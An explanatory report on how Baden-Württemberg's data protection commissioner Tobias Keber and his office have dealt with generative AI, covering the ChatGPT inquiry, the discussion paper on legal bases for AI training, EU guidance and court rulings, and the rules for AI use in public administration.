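# Tobias Keber on generative AI and data protection supervision in Baden-Württemberg

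## Tobias Keber, his office and its first response to ChatGPT

Tobias Keber, a German professor of media law, has been state commissioner for data protection and freedom of information in Baden-Württemberg, in south-west Germany, since 1 July 2023. The German abbreviation LfDI refers to both the commissioner and the data protection authority he heads in Stuttgart. He took office about seven months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, and much of what he and his staff have published since then deals with generative AI, software that produces text or images on request. They have had to work out when companies may train such software on data about people, and how town halls and schools may use it. They have also argued over who should enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems.

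### The commissioner and his powers

The state parliament elected Keber in 2023, after a period without a permanent head of the office. In his foreword to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024), the first annual report of his term, he thanked Jan Wacke, the senior official who had run the office in the interim. He wrote that he had jumped onto a moving train, and that two weeks into the job he was debating the draft AI Act with Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament. He has continued his scholarly writing and co-edits a commentary on the AI Act. LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2024* (2025) lists two articles he wrote with Henning among its references, a 2024 article about Chancellor Olaf Scholz and TikTok's handling of data and a 2025 article related to the dispute over AI supervision.

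The first commissioner, Ruth Leuze, presented her first report in 1980. She could examine only public bodies, while the state's interior ministry supervised companies. In March 2010 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Germany's arrangement broke European rules, which require supervisors to take no orders from a government. In 2011 the state made the commissioner responsible for companies too. The LfDI now supervises the state's ministries, municipalities and schools, as well as private businesses there. The office reads a January 2024 judgment of the same court as meaning that data protection law in principle binds even the state parliament (Landtag), which elects the commissioner. The parliament receives his annual report, and its Standing Committee took up the report for 2024 in *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ständigen Ausschusses*.

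Keber's office works under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data across the EU since 2018. Article 57 lists 22 tasks for an authority like his, from advising lawmakers to handling and investigating complaints. Under Article 58, the LfDI can demand information, issue warnings and reprimands, order an organisation to change or stop what it does with data, and impose fines. Most of the office's daily work involves small cases. Keber recalled that in his first weeks he had to consider what fine suits a person who tracks a partner's movements. In 2025 the office warned an online content creator over doxing, the publication of someone's private details, according to LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *41. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026). As of early 2025 it had never fined a volunteer-run club under the GDPR, which it points out when politicians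 complain of overzealous enforcement.

Three terms from the GDPR come up in nearly every dispute about AI. Personal data are any information about an identified or identifiable living person. Identification can be indirect, through a location or an online identifier, so deleting the names from a text may not be enough. The controller is the person or body that decides why and how to process the data and is responsible for the processing. In *KI, Datenschutz und öffentliche Verwaltung*, a lecture to public officials, Keber (2024) used an example from the French data protection authority: a company that trains a chatbot on publicly available web pages is the controller for the personal data in those pages, because it chose both the purpose and the material. A legal basis is a ground that makes the processing lawful, such as the consent of the person concerned or a contract with them. A controller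 needs one however useful the result would be.

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It sets safety requirements for AI systems according to what people use them for, and has banned some practices outright since February 2025. In his slides, Keber labelled it a set of product liability rules. The label is a little loose, since a separate EU directive covers compensation for defective products, but it shows that the Act treats an AI system as a product that has to be fit for the market, whereas the GDPR protects the people whose data go into the system or come out of it. A hospital that buys diagnostic software has to comply with both laws. Lawyers still have many questions to settle where the two overlap. The office's list of open points includes how the AI Act's requirement for human oversight fits with the GDPR's restrictions on fully automated decisions.

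Keber's office seldom acts alone on such matters. The data protection authorities of the federal government and the 16 states agree on common positions in the Datenschutzkonferenz (DSK). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) does the same for the EU and can also issue binding decisions in disputes between national authorities. A state office can gain some influence through these bodies. The Stuttgart office led the drafting of European guidelines on manipulative design in social media, and in 2023 the EDPB told the Irish authority to act against TikTok over pop-up windows that steered young users away from the more private settings.

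### The questions to OpenAI

ChatGPT came to the office's attention through the Italian data protection authority, which provisionally banned OpenAI on 30 March 2023 from processing the data of people in Italy. The Italian authority found that OpenAI had explained too little about the processing and had shown no legal basis for training the model. It also objected that nothing ensured the accuracy of the data and that minors lacked protection. The authority lifted the ban after OpenAI made improvements but kept its examination open.

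In April, Thuringia's data protection commissioner, TLfDI (2023), announced that the DSK was coordinating a review of ChatGPT, and warned against judging it before OpenAI had disclosed its data sources and algorithms. On 24 April the Baden-Württemberg office said that it had also asked OpenAI for information. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA statement on request to OpenAI*, the point of the request was that any provider has to explain how it processes personal data, for what purpose, and how it protects the rights of the people concerned. The same day Marit Hansen, the commissioner of Schleswig-Holstein, told AFP (*Germany launches data protection inquiry over ChatGPT*, 2023) that the state authorities had drawn up a questionnaire and expected a reply by 11 June. She wanted to know whether OpenAI had carried out a data protection impact assessment, the written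 study of risks to people that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. The Baden-Württemberg request was presumably part of this joint effort.

All of that happened before Keber's time. Wacke was in charge, and the inquiry was among the things Keber inherited.

Few people in the German debate called for a ban. Stefan Brink, a former head of the Stuttgart office, co-signed GDD's *Offener Brief an das US Unternehmen Open AI* (2023), an open letter that opposed a blanket ban and asked OpenAI to disclose its training data and explain how the system works. When members of parliament asked the federal government in June 2023 whether it planned to block ChatGPT, it replied, in a paper printed by the Deutscher Bundestag, that measures against OpenAI were primarily a matter for the independent data protection authorities.

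OpenAI replied, but the authorities found its answers incomplete enough to follow up, as Loschelder's *Datenschutzbehörden nehmen ChatGPT gründlich unter die Lupe* (2023), a law firm's newsletter, reported in November. Rhineland-Palatinate, whose commissioner Dieter Kugelmann led the DSK's AI taskforce, sent 79 follow-up questions, by the count in IAPP's *German state DPA issues questionnaire to OpenAI* (2023). Many concerned specially protected information, such as health or religion.

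By January 2024, Keber's office was describing an ongoing inquiry in which OpenAI had to answer the supervisors' questions. The authorities planned to check separately the data used to train ChatGPT, the data users enter about themselves and others, and the data ChatGPT generates about people. They also wanted to settle who is responsible when a third party builds the service into its own work. The office supported both taskforces working on this, one at the DSK and one at the EDPB.

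The EDPB's taskforce published first, releasing its *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) on 24 May 2024. The most awkward passage for OpenAI concerned accuracy. Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be factually correct, but a language model produces the statistically likely continuation of a text, which may be a false statement about a real person. OpenAI's main defence was that it told users about this. The taskforce welcomed such notices because they help people avoid misreading the output, but found them "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle".

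The taskforce partly answered this itself. Under the GDPR, whether data are accurate depends on the purpose of the processing, and the taskforce conceded that the purpose here is to train ChatGPT, not necessarily to supply correct facts. That concession could support a defence, but the taskforce immediately ruled it out by adding that the accuracy principle applies in any case. It did not explain what would satisfy the principle. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024) treated the passage as close to a verdict. GRIP's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* was more accurate in calling the conclusions preliminary and the key legal issues unresolved.

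Eight weeks later, on 18 July 2024, Keber used the finding in a lunchtime lecture on AI and data protection in public administration. He organised the lecture around ten requirements of data protection law and put accuracy first. He presented the text of Article 5, then the taskforce's passage, then the DSK's guidance of May 2024, under which a person has a right to correction and the AI application must make correction possible, for example by changing the data or retraining the model. He also quoted the Austrian authority, which says that people must in any event learn that such systems can produce false results.

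The slides consist almost entirely of quotations, too little to credit Keber with a theory of accuracy, but his selection amounts to the position that an authority using a chatbot must warn people about errors and be able to fix them. The DSK text he quoted adds that a wrong result about a person can make the processing unlawful, so officials have to check the output before putting it in anyone's file. Later in the lecture he showed a thesis that Hamburg's commissioner had published three days earlier, which holds that language models store no personal data and that people can therefore demand correction only of the inputs and outputs. If Hamburg is right, a person cannot demand that the model be retrained. Keber presented both views without choosing between them on the slides.

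The inquiry into OpenAI seems to have dropped out of public view. The contents lists of the office's reports for 2024 and 2025 have no entry on OpenAI or ChatGPT, and as of 2026 it is unclear whether the office ever closed its file. The authorities' visible work has gone into general guidance, some of which bears on accuracy. In October 2025 the DSK published advice on retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which the model looks up passages in a chosen set of documents and bases its answer on them. LfDI Baden-Württemberg categorises the advice under making generative models more reliable. The method is a technical answer to the taskforce's complaint, and probably a more useful one than another disclaimer.

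### AI in the annual reports

The office's view of AI settled down over its reports for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The 2023 report has a chapter on AI, with eight entries, and its tone suggests that the office was still taking in a major development. The opening headline introduces an alphabet of AI that starts with "A" for "Ach je" (oh dear), a comparison with the atomic bomb. The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* had asked in May 2023 whether OpenAI's technology was as dangerous as the bomb. The office answered that this remained to be seen, acknowledged that the potential of generative AI was impressive, and then noted that data protection law has no exception for AI.

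That chapter is unsigned, so its casual attitude to the bomb should be attributed to the office. Its serious argument is that neural networks are so complex that nobody can say exactly how one arrived at a given result, a point similar to one the EU's Court of Justice made in 2022 in a case about screening airline passengers. Yet under Article 22 of the GDPR, a person must be able to contest an automated decision that seriously affects them, which is hard to do without knowing the grounds. The office concluded that society as a whole must decide how much transparency it wants, a mild conclusion for an argument that began with an individual right.

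In his foreword to that report, Keber wrote that he wanted data protection to make new technologies possible through privacy by design, meaning protection built in from the start. He also wanted his office to grow into a centre of expertise on AI for the state. As an example of its work, he cited LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Legal bases in data protection for the use of artificial intelligence* (2023), a discussion paper that he called the first of its kind in Germany and perhaps in Europe.

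In the cases from 2023, the office advised people who were planning a purchase. A radiology practice asked whether it could use AI software to support diagnosis. The office doubted that the ordinary treatment contract covered this, since such software was not yet standard medical practice. If the supplier also wanted patients' data to improve its product, the practice would need each patient's explicit consent, because improving the product does not contribute to that patient's treatment. A doctor, not the software, had to make the final decision on treatment. The office added that doctors will struggle to explain to patients what they are consenting to when hardly anyone can follow how the software works.

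The report for 2024 lacks the earlier excitement about AI, and Keber's foreword does not mention the subject. He looks back to 1980, quotes Leuze's complaint that authorities were replacing considered individual decisions with schematic notices, and leaves readers to draw the parallel. He also writes that questions about how the many new EU digital laws fit together had pushed the office past its capacity. AI now appears throughout the rest of the report. The opening chapter covers the AI Act, a revised discussion paper and a new DSK working group on AI, which Baden-Württemberg chairs jointly with Rhineland-Palatinate. Later, the departments report on AI in schools, businesses and swimming pools.

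In the foreword to the report for 2025, Keber again mentioned AI, as one of several pressures on society alongside digitalisation in general and a growing dependence on digital technology. He titled the report "Protect people, shape technology" and argued that technology and law can both be shaped, provided that people's needs come first. The office says it again put a strong emphasis on advice about AI, especially in education and health, and singles out MEDI:CUS, a project for a cloud-based system for medical data. But AI no longer appears in any heading in the departments' case chapters, and the entries on AI are in the chapters on cooperation and events. Headings are a crude measure, since cases filed under other topics may well involve AI, but they do suggest that the work had moved from individual inquiries towards rules that the German authorities write together.

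Complaints to the office jumped to more than 7,600 in 2025, Keber said in heise online's *Data protection protects the weaker against powerful actors*, but that total covers every subject, so it doesn't show how many people complained about AI. Baden-Württemberg also chairs the DSK in 2026, and Keber described the role in his foreword as a chance to shape data protection well beyond his state.

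## When personal data may be used to train and run AI: the 2023 discussion paper and its revision

The paper that Keber presented as the first of its kind in Germany deals only with the legal basis a company or authority has for putting personal data into an AI system or using what comes out. LfDI Baden-Württemberg published the German original, *Rechtsgrundlagen im Datenschutz beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz*, on 7 November 2023 and accepted comments until 1 February 2024, according to DataGuidance. Version 2.0 followed under the same title on 17 October 2024, and the office was still directing readers to it as the current version in September 2026.

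Nobody signed either version, so the positions in them are the office's. The footnotes cite an article that Keber and Maslewski published in a data protection journal in 2023.

The office chose the name "discussion paper" to make clear that it was not laying down final rules, even on individual points. In version 2.0 it called its views work in progress and warned that they might not last long, because more German and European guidance was coming. The European guidance arrived two months later. The office also limited the paper's scope, leaving out the rights of the people concerned, transparency, bias, data security, impact assessments and transfers of data outside the EU. A company can therefore find a sound legal basis in the paper and still break the GDPR, for instance because it cannot erase someone's data on request. The checklist at the end of 2.0 includes a reminder that these other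 duties still apply.

### Five phases, each with its own legal basis

Almost anything done with personal data counts as processing under the GDPR. The office divides the life of an AI system into five phases: collecting training data, training, providing the system, using it, and using its output. Each phase needs its own legal basis because the purpose and often the responsible organisation change along the way. Under what German lawyers call the double-door model, the sender needs a legal basis to pass data on, and the recipient needs its own to receive them.

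Suppose a company downloads text from public websites, trains a language model on it and offers a chatbot. One of the pages is a local news story about a woman who sued her landlord. Downloading the story counts as processing her personal data, even though anyone can read it online, so the company needs a legal basis before training begins. It also needs one for training on the story and for any later fine-tuning, meaning extra training to improve or specialise the model. Whether offering the chatbot processes the woman's data again depends on whether the model still "contains" them, which the authorities dispute.

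If a letting agency subscribes to the chatbot and types in a flat applicant's name, the agency decides the purpose of the query. It is therefore the controller for that name and needs its own legal basis. The GDPR's exemption for purely private activities does not cover businesses. If the agency then copies the answer into the applicant's file, it links the generated text to a real person. LfDI Baden-Württemberg treats this as new processing with a new risk, even if the text was not previously linked to anyone.

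At this second stage, the chatbot company may be a processor, handling the applicant's name on the agency's instructions and relying on the agency's legal basis. It is no longer just a processor if it also uses what customers type to improve its product, because it is then pursuing its own purpose. The office checks both what the parties have agreed and whether they handle the data that way in practice.

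### Whether a trained model contains personal data

If the model contains data about the woman in the news story, the company needs a legal basis for making the model available, and she may be able to demand that the company erase her data from it.

To build a language model, training software converts text into numbered fragments, called tokens, and stores what it learns from them as a very large set of numerical weights, not as a list of people. The Danish data protection authority regards the result as an aggregate, not as personal data. Hamburg's commissioner came to the same conclusion in the thesis that Keber showed to officials in July 2024. But models sometimes reproduce their training text. In its comments on version 1.0, *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionspapier*, the law firm Scheja und Partner cited research in which targeted queries extracted names, phone numbers and social media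 accounts.

In version 1.0, the office had assessed whether a model is itself personal data mainly by considering attacks on models. In a membership inference attack, someone tries to work out whose data were in the training set. In a model inversion attack, they try to reconstruct training data from the model. If such attacks are reasonably likely, given the cost, the time and the available technology, the model may count as personal data. Scheja und Partner found this discussion too brief to be useful and thought a successful attack was still very unlikely.

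Version 2.0 adds a reply to Hamburg and Denmark. The office argues that even if they are right, a provider that offers a model to the public must check whether users can extract personal data from it, and that this check must cover the whole system. In the office's view, a provider is responsible for statements about people that arise only through the AI application if, and only if, the provider could reasonably have expected the prompt.

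The office illustrates this with two prompts. The first asks "Who is [Name]?" The second gives the person's name, date of birth, birthplace and city, and asks what they are accused of having done on a certain day. The office probably means that every chatbot provider has to expect the short question, while the long one is the user's own doing, though it does not say so. When asked the short question, a model that has seen a common name thousands of times may give a birthday that belongs to no identifiable person. The office says that wrong birthdays usually arise this way. In the long prompt, the user has already identified one person, and the model adds the alleged crime.

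This reading is awkward because it makes the provider least responsible for the answer that can do the most damage. The office softens this by requiring a case-by-case check of whether technical measures can block such prompts, but it does not say how much a provider must do.

### Consent and contract

Consent works badly as a legal basis for training AI. A company that scrapes the web does not know whose data it is collecting, so it cannot ask for their consent. When a company does know the people, as with its own customers, they can still withdraw their consent at any time. The company then has to erase their data unless it has another legal basis or an exception applies, and removing one person's data from a trained model may be disproportionately hard or may damage the model.

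Consent must also be informed, and the opacity of AI systems makes this difficult, just as it did for the radiology practice. LfDI Baden-Württemberg thinks it helps somewhat to tell people why their data is processed and who is responsible. It sees no special problem with consent for ordinary account data, such as a chatbot user's login details, as long as the provider does not use the data for further development.

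A contract can justify processing personal data only if the processing is objectively indispensable to the contract's main subject. The EU Court of Justice set that standard in a 2023 case involving Meta, and providers cannot avoid it by adding a clause to their terms of use. The office gives the example of a person who orders a speech generator trained on her own voice. The contract can cover using the recordings needed for that, but not using them to improve the provider's underlying model, which is at best useful for the contract.

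A contract between two parties also cannot waive the rights of a third. The letting agency's subscription therefore gives the agency no legal basis for entering an applicant's name, although it might cover a user who enters her own name to see what the chatbot produces about her.

The remaining grounds are of little use to a company like the one in the example. A company can rely on a legal obligation only where a law leaves it no choice. The protection of vital interests might allow a hospital to use an AI system on an unresponsive emergency patient, but the office can hardly imagine an emergency that would require training one.

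Companies often want to train AI on data they already hold for another purpose, such as old customer orders. Under the GDPR, they must then check whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, which depends on how closely the two are linked and what the customers could reasonably expect. In version 1.0, the office wrote that the company also needs a new legal basis, but noted that lawyers disagreed. In version 2.0, it only describes the point as disputed and refers readers to the literature, including work by Keber and Maslewski.

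### Legitimate interests

That leaves Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which allows processing for legitimate interests if the processing passes a three-step test. Public authorities cannot use this provision for their official tasks and need a legal basis in other laws.

Almost any lawful interest passes the first step, including a purely commercial one such as building a better product, but an interest in something the AI Act prohibits does not. Describing the interest precisely makes the risks easier to judge later.

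The second step is necessity. The company may not use personal data if it could achieve the same result just as effectively with anonymised or synthetic data and could reasonably be expected to do so.

In the third step, the company weighs its interests against those of the people concerned. The office gives the example of driver-assistance software, which manufacturers train on film of real traffic. Safer roads count in the manufacturer's favour, and so does the fact that the software only has to recognise "a cyclist" without identifying the person. Recording people sitting outside a roadside café counts against the manufacturer, because they are not taking part in traffic and do not expect a carmaker to record them. Blurring or otherwise disguising the people in the film can reduce the intrusion considerably.

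LfDI Baden-Württemberg gives no general verdict on large language models because they differ too much. In its view, a developer has a better case for using personal data if the model brings concrete benefits, the public can use it freely and the developer has ruled out dangerous uses as far as possible. It also helps that training aims to model language in general, not to profile anyone. A detail that occurs only once in the training data will probably be lost among the rest and never appear unchanged in the output.

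On the other side, a language model may intrude more deeply than a classical statistical model, because it is more opaque and people lose control over their data. People's expectations also matter. The office suggests that, given recent technical progress, people who publish something online may have to expect others to reuse it. People have less reason to expect reuse of information that someone else posted about them, and private individuals have less reason to expect it than public figures.

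In version 1.0, the office's only remark specifically about language models in this test was the comparison with classical statistics, which counted against them. Most of what version 2.0 adds counts in their favour, though some points are weaker than others. One of the weaker points is that rare details vanish in the mass of data. This is a statement about probability, and Scheja und Partner had already pointed to research showing that larger models are more prone to memorise their training data.

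Legitimate interests alone cannot justify using data about health, religion, political opinions and some other subjects, which Article 9 of the GDPR specially protects. The controller also needs one of the exceptions in that article, which the office reads narrowly. The office adds that harmless data can become sensitive later if someone can infer a person's health from them. This matters a great deal for web scraping, because any large collection of web text will contain sensitive data and the paper offers scrapers no ready exception.

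The office concludes that legitimate interests are a particularly suitable legal basis for most AI processing but provide only limited legal certainty, because someone always has to weigh the individual case. This is uncomfortable for a small company, which has to do the weighing itself and learns whether it got it right only if an authority or a court examines the case.

### The law firm's objections

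The office said it had received numerous comments from practitioners and members of the public, and in version 2.0 it named Scheja und Partner as having sent a detailed one. The firm's main complaint was that the office had introduced five phases but largely ignored them when discussing the legal bases. Consent, for example, is practically impossible to obtain for web scraping but common when a shop uses a finished AI tool to send advertising to customers who agreed to it. The firm set out the differences in tables. It also asked the office to address accuracy, and cases in which one company supplies data and another trains on them, each as a separate controller.

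Version 2.0 includes much of this. Its section on consent now covers each phase in turn. In a new example, a publisher supplies a dataset to an AI developer. The publisher must make sure that it may pass the data on, and the developer should get a contractual assurance that the data are lawful. There are a few sentences on accuracy, mostly about whether a false statement concerns an identifiable person.

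The office kept its strict position on necessity. In version 1.0 it had written that the rule for AI was not "the more, the better" but only what is strictly needed. The firm replied that this misunderstood machine learning, because some systems cannot exist without huge amounts of data and a broad dataset can prevent distorted results. In support, it cited the article that Keber, the office's own commissioner, had written with Maslewski. In version 2.0 the office changed the wording to what is needed "for the purpose" in question. It also took up the firm's point about distorted results, but stressed that the AI Act lets developers use sensitive data to correct bias only exceptionally and with the smallest dataset that will do.

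The reworded slogan allows more than the office may have intended. If the purpose is to build a capable general language model, that purpose requires an enormous amount of text.

The firm also wanted efficiency and cost to count when a company compares alternatives. Otherwise, it argued, the law would have to favor paper files over digital ones and letters over email. It also objected to the office's example that nobody needs AI facial recognition just to see who is at the door. Facial recognition uses biometric data, the firm argued, which fall under Article 9, so legitimate interests could not justify it anyway. The objection is correct on this narrow point, but version 2.0 keeps the example.

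### What later decisions have done to the paper

On 17 December 2024 the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, which the Irish authority had requested. It concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about people from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries are both insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Under this test, Hamburg's thesis does not hold as a general rule. The Stuttgart office's approach is closer to the opinion, since it had also considered what data users can get out of a model. But the EDPB expects developers to document why their model meets the test, which is more than version 2.0 required.

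The EDPB also accepted legitimate interests as a possible ground for developing and using models, with the same three steps. It also addressed what happens if the developer trained the model unlawfully, a question the discussion paper had left open. A company that deploys someone else's model should appropriately check how it was developed. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, and the original violation does not make that operation unlawful. For the letting agency, buying a chatbot subscription without asking any questions is therefore risky.

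On 4 September 2025 the EU Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*, a case about comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. An EU agency had replaced the names with codes and passed the comments to a consultancy. The court held that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, because it depends on whether the holder has means reasonably likely to identify the people. Version 2.0 had cited the lower court's judgment, noting that it was not final, and the Court of Justice has since set that judgment aside. The paper's reasoning needs little change, since it already required actual or potential access to the identifying information. The court did not have to decide how this applies to AI models, but the ruling suggests that the same model could be personal data for the developer, who has the training text, and not for a customer with no realistic way of extracting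 any of it.

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne came closest to testing the paper's main conclusion. A consumer organisation from North Rhine-Westphalia asked it to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. On 23 May 2025, in expedited proceedings, the court rejected the request and accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis. It found that training needs large amounts of data, which nobody can reliably anonymise in full, and gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private. The court was generous to Meta on sensitive data about third parties, holding that the ban on processing such data takes effect only once the person concerned asks for removal.

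The judgment supports the office's position on the choice of legal basis and the law firm's position on the need for large datasets. It gives less support to the company in the example, because the pages it scraped mention people who have no account with it and no settings to change. According to a paper of the Landtag Baden-Württemberg, the commissioner told a parliamentary committee that courts were citing version 2.0, including the Cologne court in the Meta case. He added that AI and data protection are not always easy to reconcile, but that it can be done with suitable rules.

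The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws proposed on 19 November 2025, would change some of those rules. It would state in the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI, subject to the balancing test and an unconditional right to object. It would also create an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set or a model despite efforts to keep them out, which would fill much of the legal gap that the discussion paper leaves for web scrapers. Under a third change, whether data count as personal would depend on who holds them. The Commission says this follows the court's case law.

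In February 2026 the EDPB, to which the German authorities belong, and the EU's own data protection supervisor urged lawmakers not to adopt the new definition, which they said went far beyond a technical adjustment. The amendments need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments. Under the new provision on legitimate interests, companies would no longer have to argue over whether this ground can apply to AI, but they would still have to weigh the interests involved, which the office considers the source of the uncertainty.

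## How authorities and schools in Baden-Württemberg may use AI

Most public bodies, such as town halls, will never train a language model. They buy access to one or find out that their staff already use one, and then want to know what to check. The German data protection authorities first answered this question jointly in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Datenschutz* (2024), a guide dated 6 May for organisations that want to use AI applications, especially chatbots.

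### Guidance on choosing and using a chatbot

The DSK arranged the guide to follow the steps of a purchase. An authority should first write down what it wants the application for, because without a fixed purpose nobody can tell whether the personal data are necessary. Some uses need no personal data, such as a geological survey using AI to reassess old maps of raw materials. The DSK warned that intensive processing of citizens' data may need a specific law that deals with its risks.

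The DSK prefers closed systems, in which a limited group of people uses the application in a sealed-off environment and the provider does not train on their input. With an open system, such as a public chatbot in the cloud, an official's input leaves the authority and may turn up in answers to other people. The authority should also give its staff written rules with examples of allowed and forbidden uses. Without them, staff may use chatbots on their own initiative, which the DSK assumed was already happening in many authorities.

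The most demanding passage concerns decisions with legal effect, which the GDPR generally reserves for humans. The official must be actually free to decide differently, not just sign the decision, and must check the AI's results even when the office is understaffed, time is short or the AI's suggestion is opaque. Authorities that buy AI because they are short of staff will find this hard to comply with.

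The DSK's guide of October 2025 covers retrieval-augmented generation, which a town could use to let a chatbot look up its by-laws and opening hours. If a by-law changes, the town replaces the document without changing the model. The model still writes the answer and can get it wrong.

The 2024 guide refers readers to the Stuttgart office's discussion paper for an overview of legal bases. The office probably had a larger part in the 2025 guide, since it co-chairs the DSK's working group on AI. In the committee report of the Landtag Baden-Württemberg, the commissioner counts that guide among the papers his own office issued.

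Keber's influence on the DSK's AI work has been harder to identify since he became chair in 2026. That June, his office published its own paper on AI in the administration and made it subject to any later statement by the DSK or the EDPB. So halfway through his year as chair, there was apparently still no joint position on the legal basis town halls need.

By mid-2024 the authorities had produced so much guidance that the office built an index to it, called ONKIDA. Keber announced in his lunchtime lecture on 18 July 2024 that it had gone online that day. The November 2025 edition, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Orientierungshilfen-Navigator KI & Datenschutz (ONKIDA)* (2025), is a grid of ten GDPR requirements and 13 documents, including French, Austrian and British ones. It gives the page or paragraph where each document deals with a requirement. The office sees a very uniform reading of the law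 on the whole, but Hamburg's thesis that language models contain no personal data, which the grid also links to, is a large exception. The office's own discussion paper gets a minus for accuracy, the requirement at the top of Keber's list.

### The general clause

Authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests to process personal data for their official tasks, because the legislature should decide what the state may do with people's data. Otherwise an authority would weigh its own convenience against the rights of citizens who cannot choose a different authority.

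Authorities usually have to use Article 6(1)(e) instead, which covers tasks in the public interest and the exercise of official authority. LfDI Baden-Württemberg explains in version 2.0 of the discussion paper that authorities can use this provision only together with another EU or national law. If no more specific law applies in Baden-Württemberg, they use the general clause in section 4 of the state data protection act (LDSG).

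The office read the clause narrowly in 2024. Another law must have given the authority the task, and processing the data with AI must be strictly necessary for it. AI is not strictly necessary just because it makes the work easier or cheaper. The clause is so general that it can justify only mild intrusions. It normally does not cover training an AI system, since an authority can usually do its job without developing one. An authority also may not use the clause to give data to a supplier that trains on them, but it may use a supplier that processes the data only on the authority's behalf.

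The office also warned that if nobody can fully explain the processing, that alone may indicate a serious intrusion, for which the authority would need a specific law. Applied consistently, this requirement would keep systems as opaque as language models away from most citizens' files.

### Section 3a and the operating-tool test

The state government wanted to give authorities more freedom to use AI. In its draft of September 2025, Landesregierung Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Landesdatenschutzgesetzes und anderer Gesetze*, it called AI an indispensable part of its digital strategy and promised greater efficiency and better services. Parliament passed the law on 4 February 2026, and it took effect at the end of that month. In the final text, Gesetzblatt für Baden-Württemberg's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Landesdatenschutzgesetzes und anderer Gesetze* (2026), the new section 3a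 consists of one sentence: without prejudice to other provisions, the use of AI systems to process personal data is permissible if the conditions for processing those data as such are met.

This could be taken to mean that clerks may use AI for anything they may already do with a file. The office had objected to that idea in October 2025 in its opinion on the draft, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Landesdatenschutzgesetzes und anderer Gesetze* (2025). It argued that AI is not always a simple operating tool, that section 3a could cover mild intrusions at most, and that the section gave authorities no advantage over the general clause. It also found many of the government's claims for AI barely proven and doubted that a technology that uses so much energy "saves resources".

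The office proposed instead that any AI system with more than a mild effect on people's rights first go through a regulatory sandbox, a controlled test environment, usually with the office taking part. The government could then approve that class of system by regulation if the tests went well, but parliament would have to pass a specific law if a high risk remained. Parliament rejected this approach and adopted section 3a exactly as drafted.

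Four months later, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's short paper *KI-Einsatz durch die Verwaltung* (10 June 2026) explained how to apply section 3a. The office reads the section as merely declaratory. It confirms that authorities may in principle use AI, but they still need a separate legal basis, such as the general clause. The official reasons for the bill had described AI as a further operating tool for the administration, and the office treats this description as a limit. Section 3a therefore covers AI only if it neither adds an intrusion of its own nor makes the existing one considerably deeper. How deep an intrusion goes depends mainly on the kind and amount of data and on the method of analysis, criteria the office takes from the Federal Constitutional Court's February 2023 judgment on police data analysis.

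The list of operating tools has five categories:

- software that follows rules written entirely by humans;
- mathematical optimisation;
- tasks that simple statistics, such as averages, would do just as well;
- narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting incoming documents, finding duplicates, checking whether an application is complete or suggesting redactions;
- preparing or following up a human decision, for example by summarising a text or improving its language.

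The opposing list covers uses that normally need a specific law. These include profiling, predictions about individuals, complex pattern analysis across people or cases, matching data across administrative procedures, and processing large amounts of personal data or the sensitive data that Article 9 of the GDPR protects. An authority also cannot rely on the general clause if the AI steers the decision, for instance by screening out unusual cases or anticipating the legal assessment.

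Suppose a town receives 200 applications for 60 stalls at its Christmas market. An AI system sorts them by type of goods, flags one trader's missing insurance certificate, and adds a short summary to the top of each file. An official reads the applications and decides who gets a stall. By the office's test, the general clause allows the town to use AI in this way.

Now the town extends the system so that it looks up each trader in the town's records of fines and unpaid fees, estimates who is likely to cause trouble, and produces a ranking with draft rejections for the official to sign. The system now matches data across procedures, makes predictions about people and largely determines the outcome. Any one of these functions would normally require a specific law, and the town has none.

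A ranking without the background checks is harder to classify. The office allows AI to sort and prioritise as long as the official makes the decision. But if the official starts at the top of the list and stops after 60 names, the ranking determines who gets a stall. Summaries, which the office also permits, raise the same problem. If a summary leaves out the one unusual fact in an application, the official won't know the case is unusual without reading the application. Whether the system is an operating tool therefore depends partly on how officials use it, which a town cannot learn from the product description.

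### How much the June 2026 paper allows

The first three categories on the permitted list allow authorities little that they could not already do. They describe software that generally does not count as an AI system, such as the spreadsheets and rule-based programs that authorities were using long before section 3a was proposed. The office took the categories from a recital of the AI Act and from the European Commission's guidelines on the definition of an AI system. The amended LDSG adopts the Act's definition, so section 3a hardly applies to such software.

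The office mainly permits AI for narrow procedural tasks and for help before or after a human decision. For these uses it drew on Article 6(3) of the AI Act, which exempts some systems in sensitive fields from the high-risk rules. This is practical, because an authority has to check that provision anyway. But Article 6(3) is about the risk of a product, while the office is asking how deeply the state intrudes on a person's rights. The office does not explain why the same examples should settle both questions.

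The office is also too optimistic about sensitive data. It writes that checking applications, sorting documents and suggesting redactions will not normally involve processing such data. That may be true of applications for market stalls, but an application for a disabled parking permit contains medical evidence, and a system that checks whether the evidence is complete has to process it. The office does say, though not in its list of examples, that such processing needs an express exception under Article 9, so a careful authority will find the right answer.

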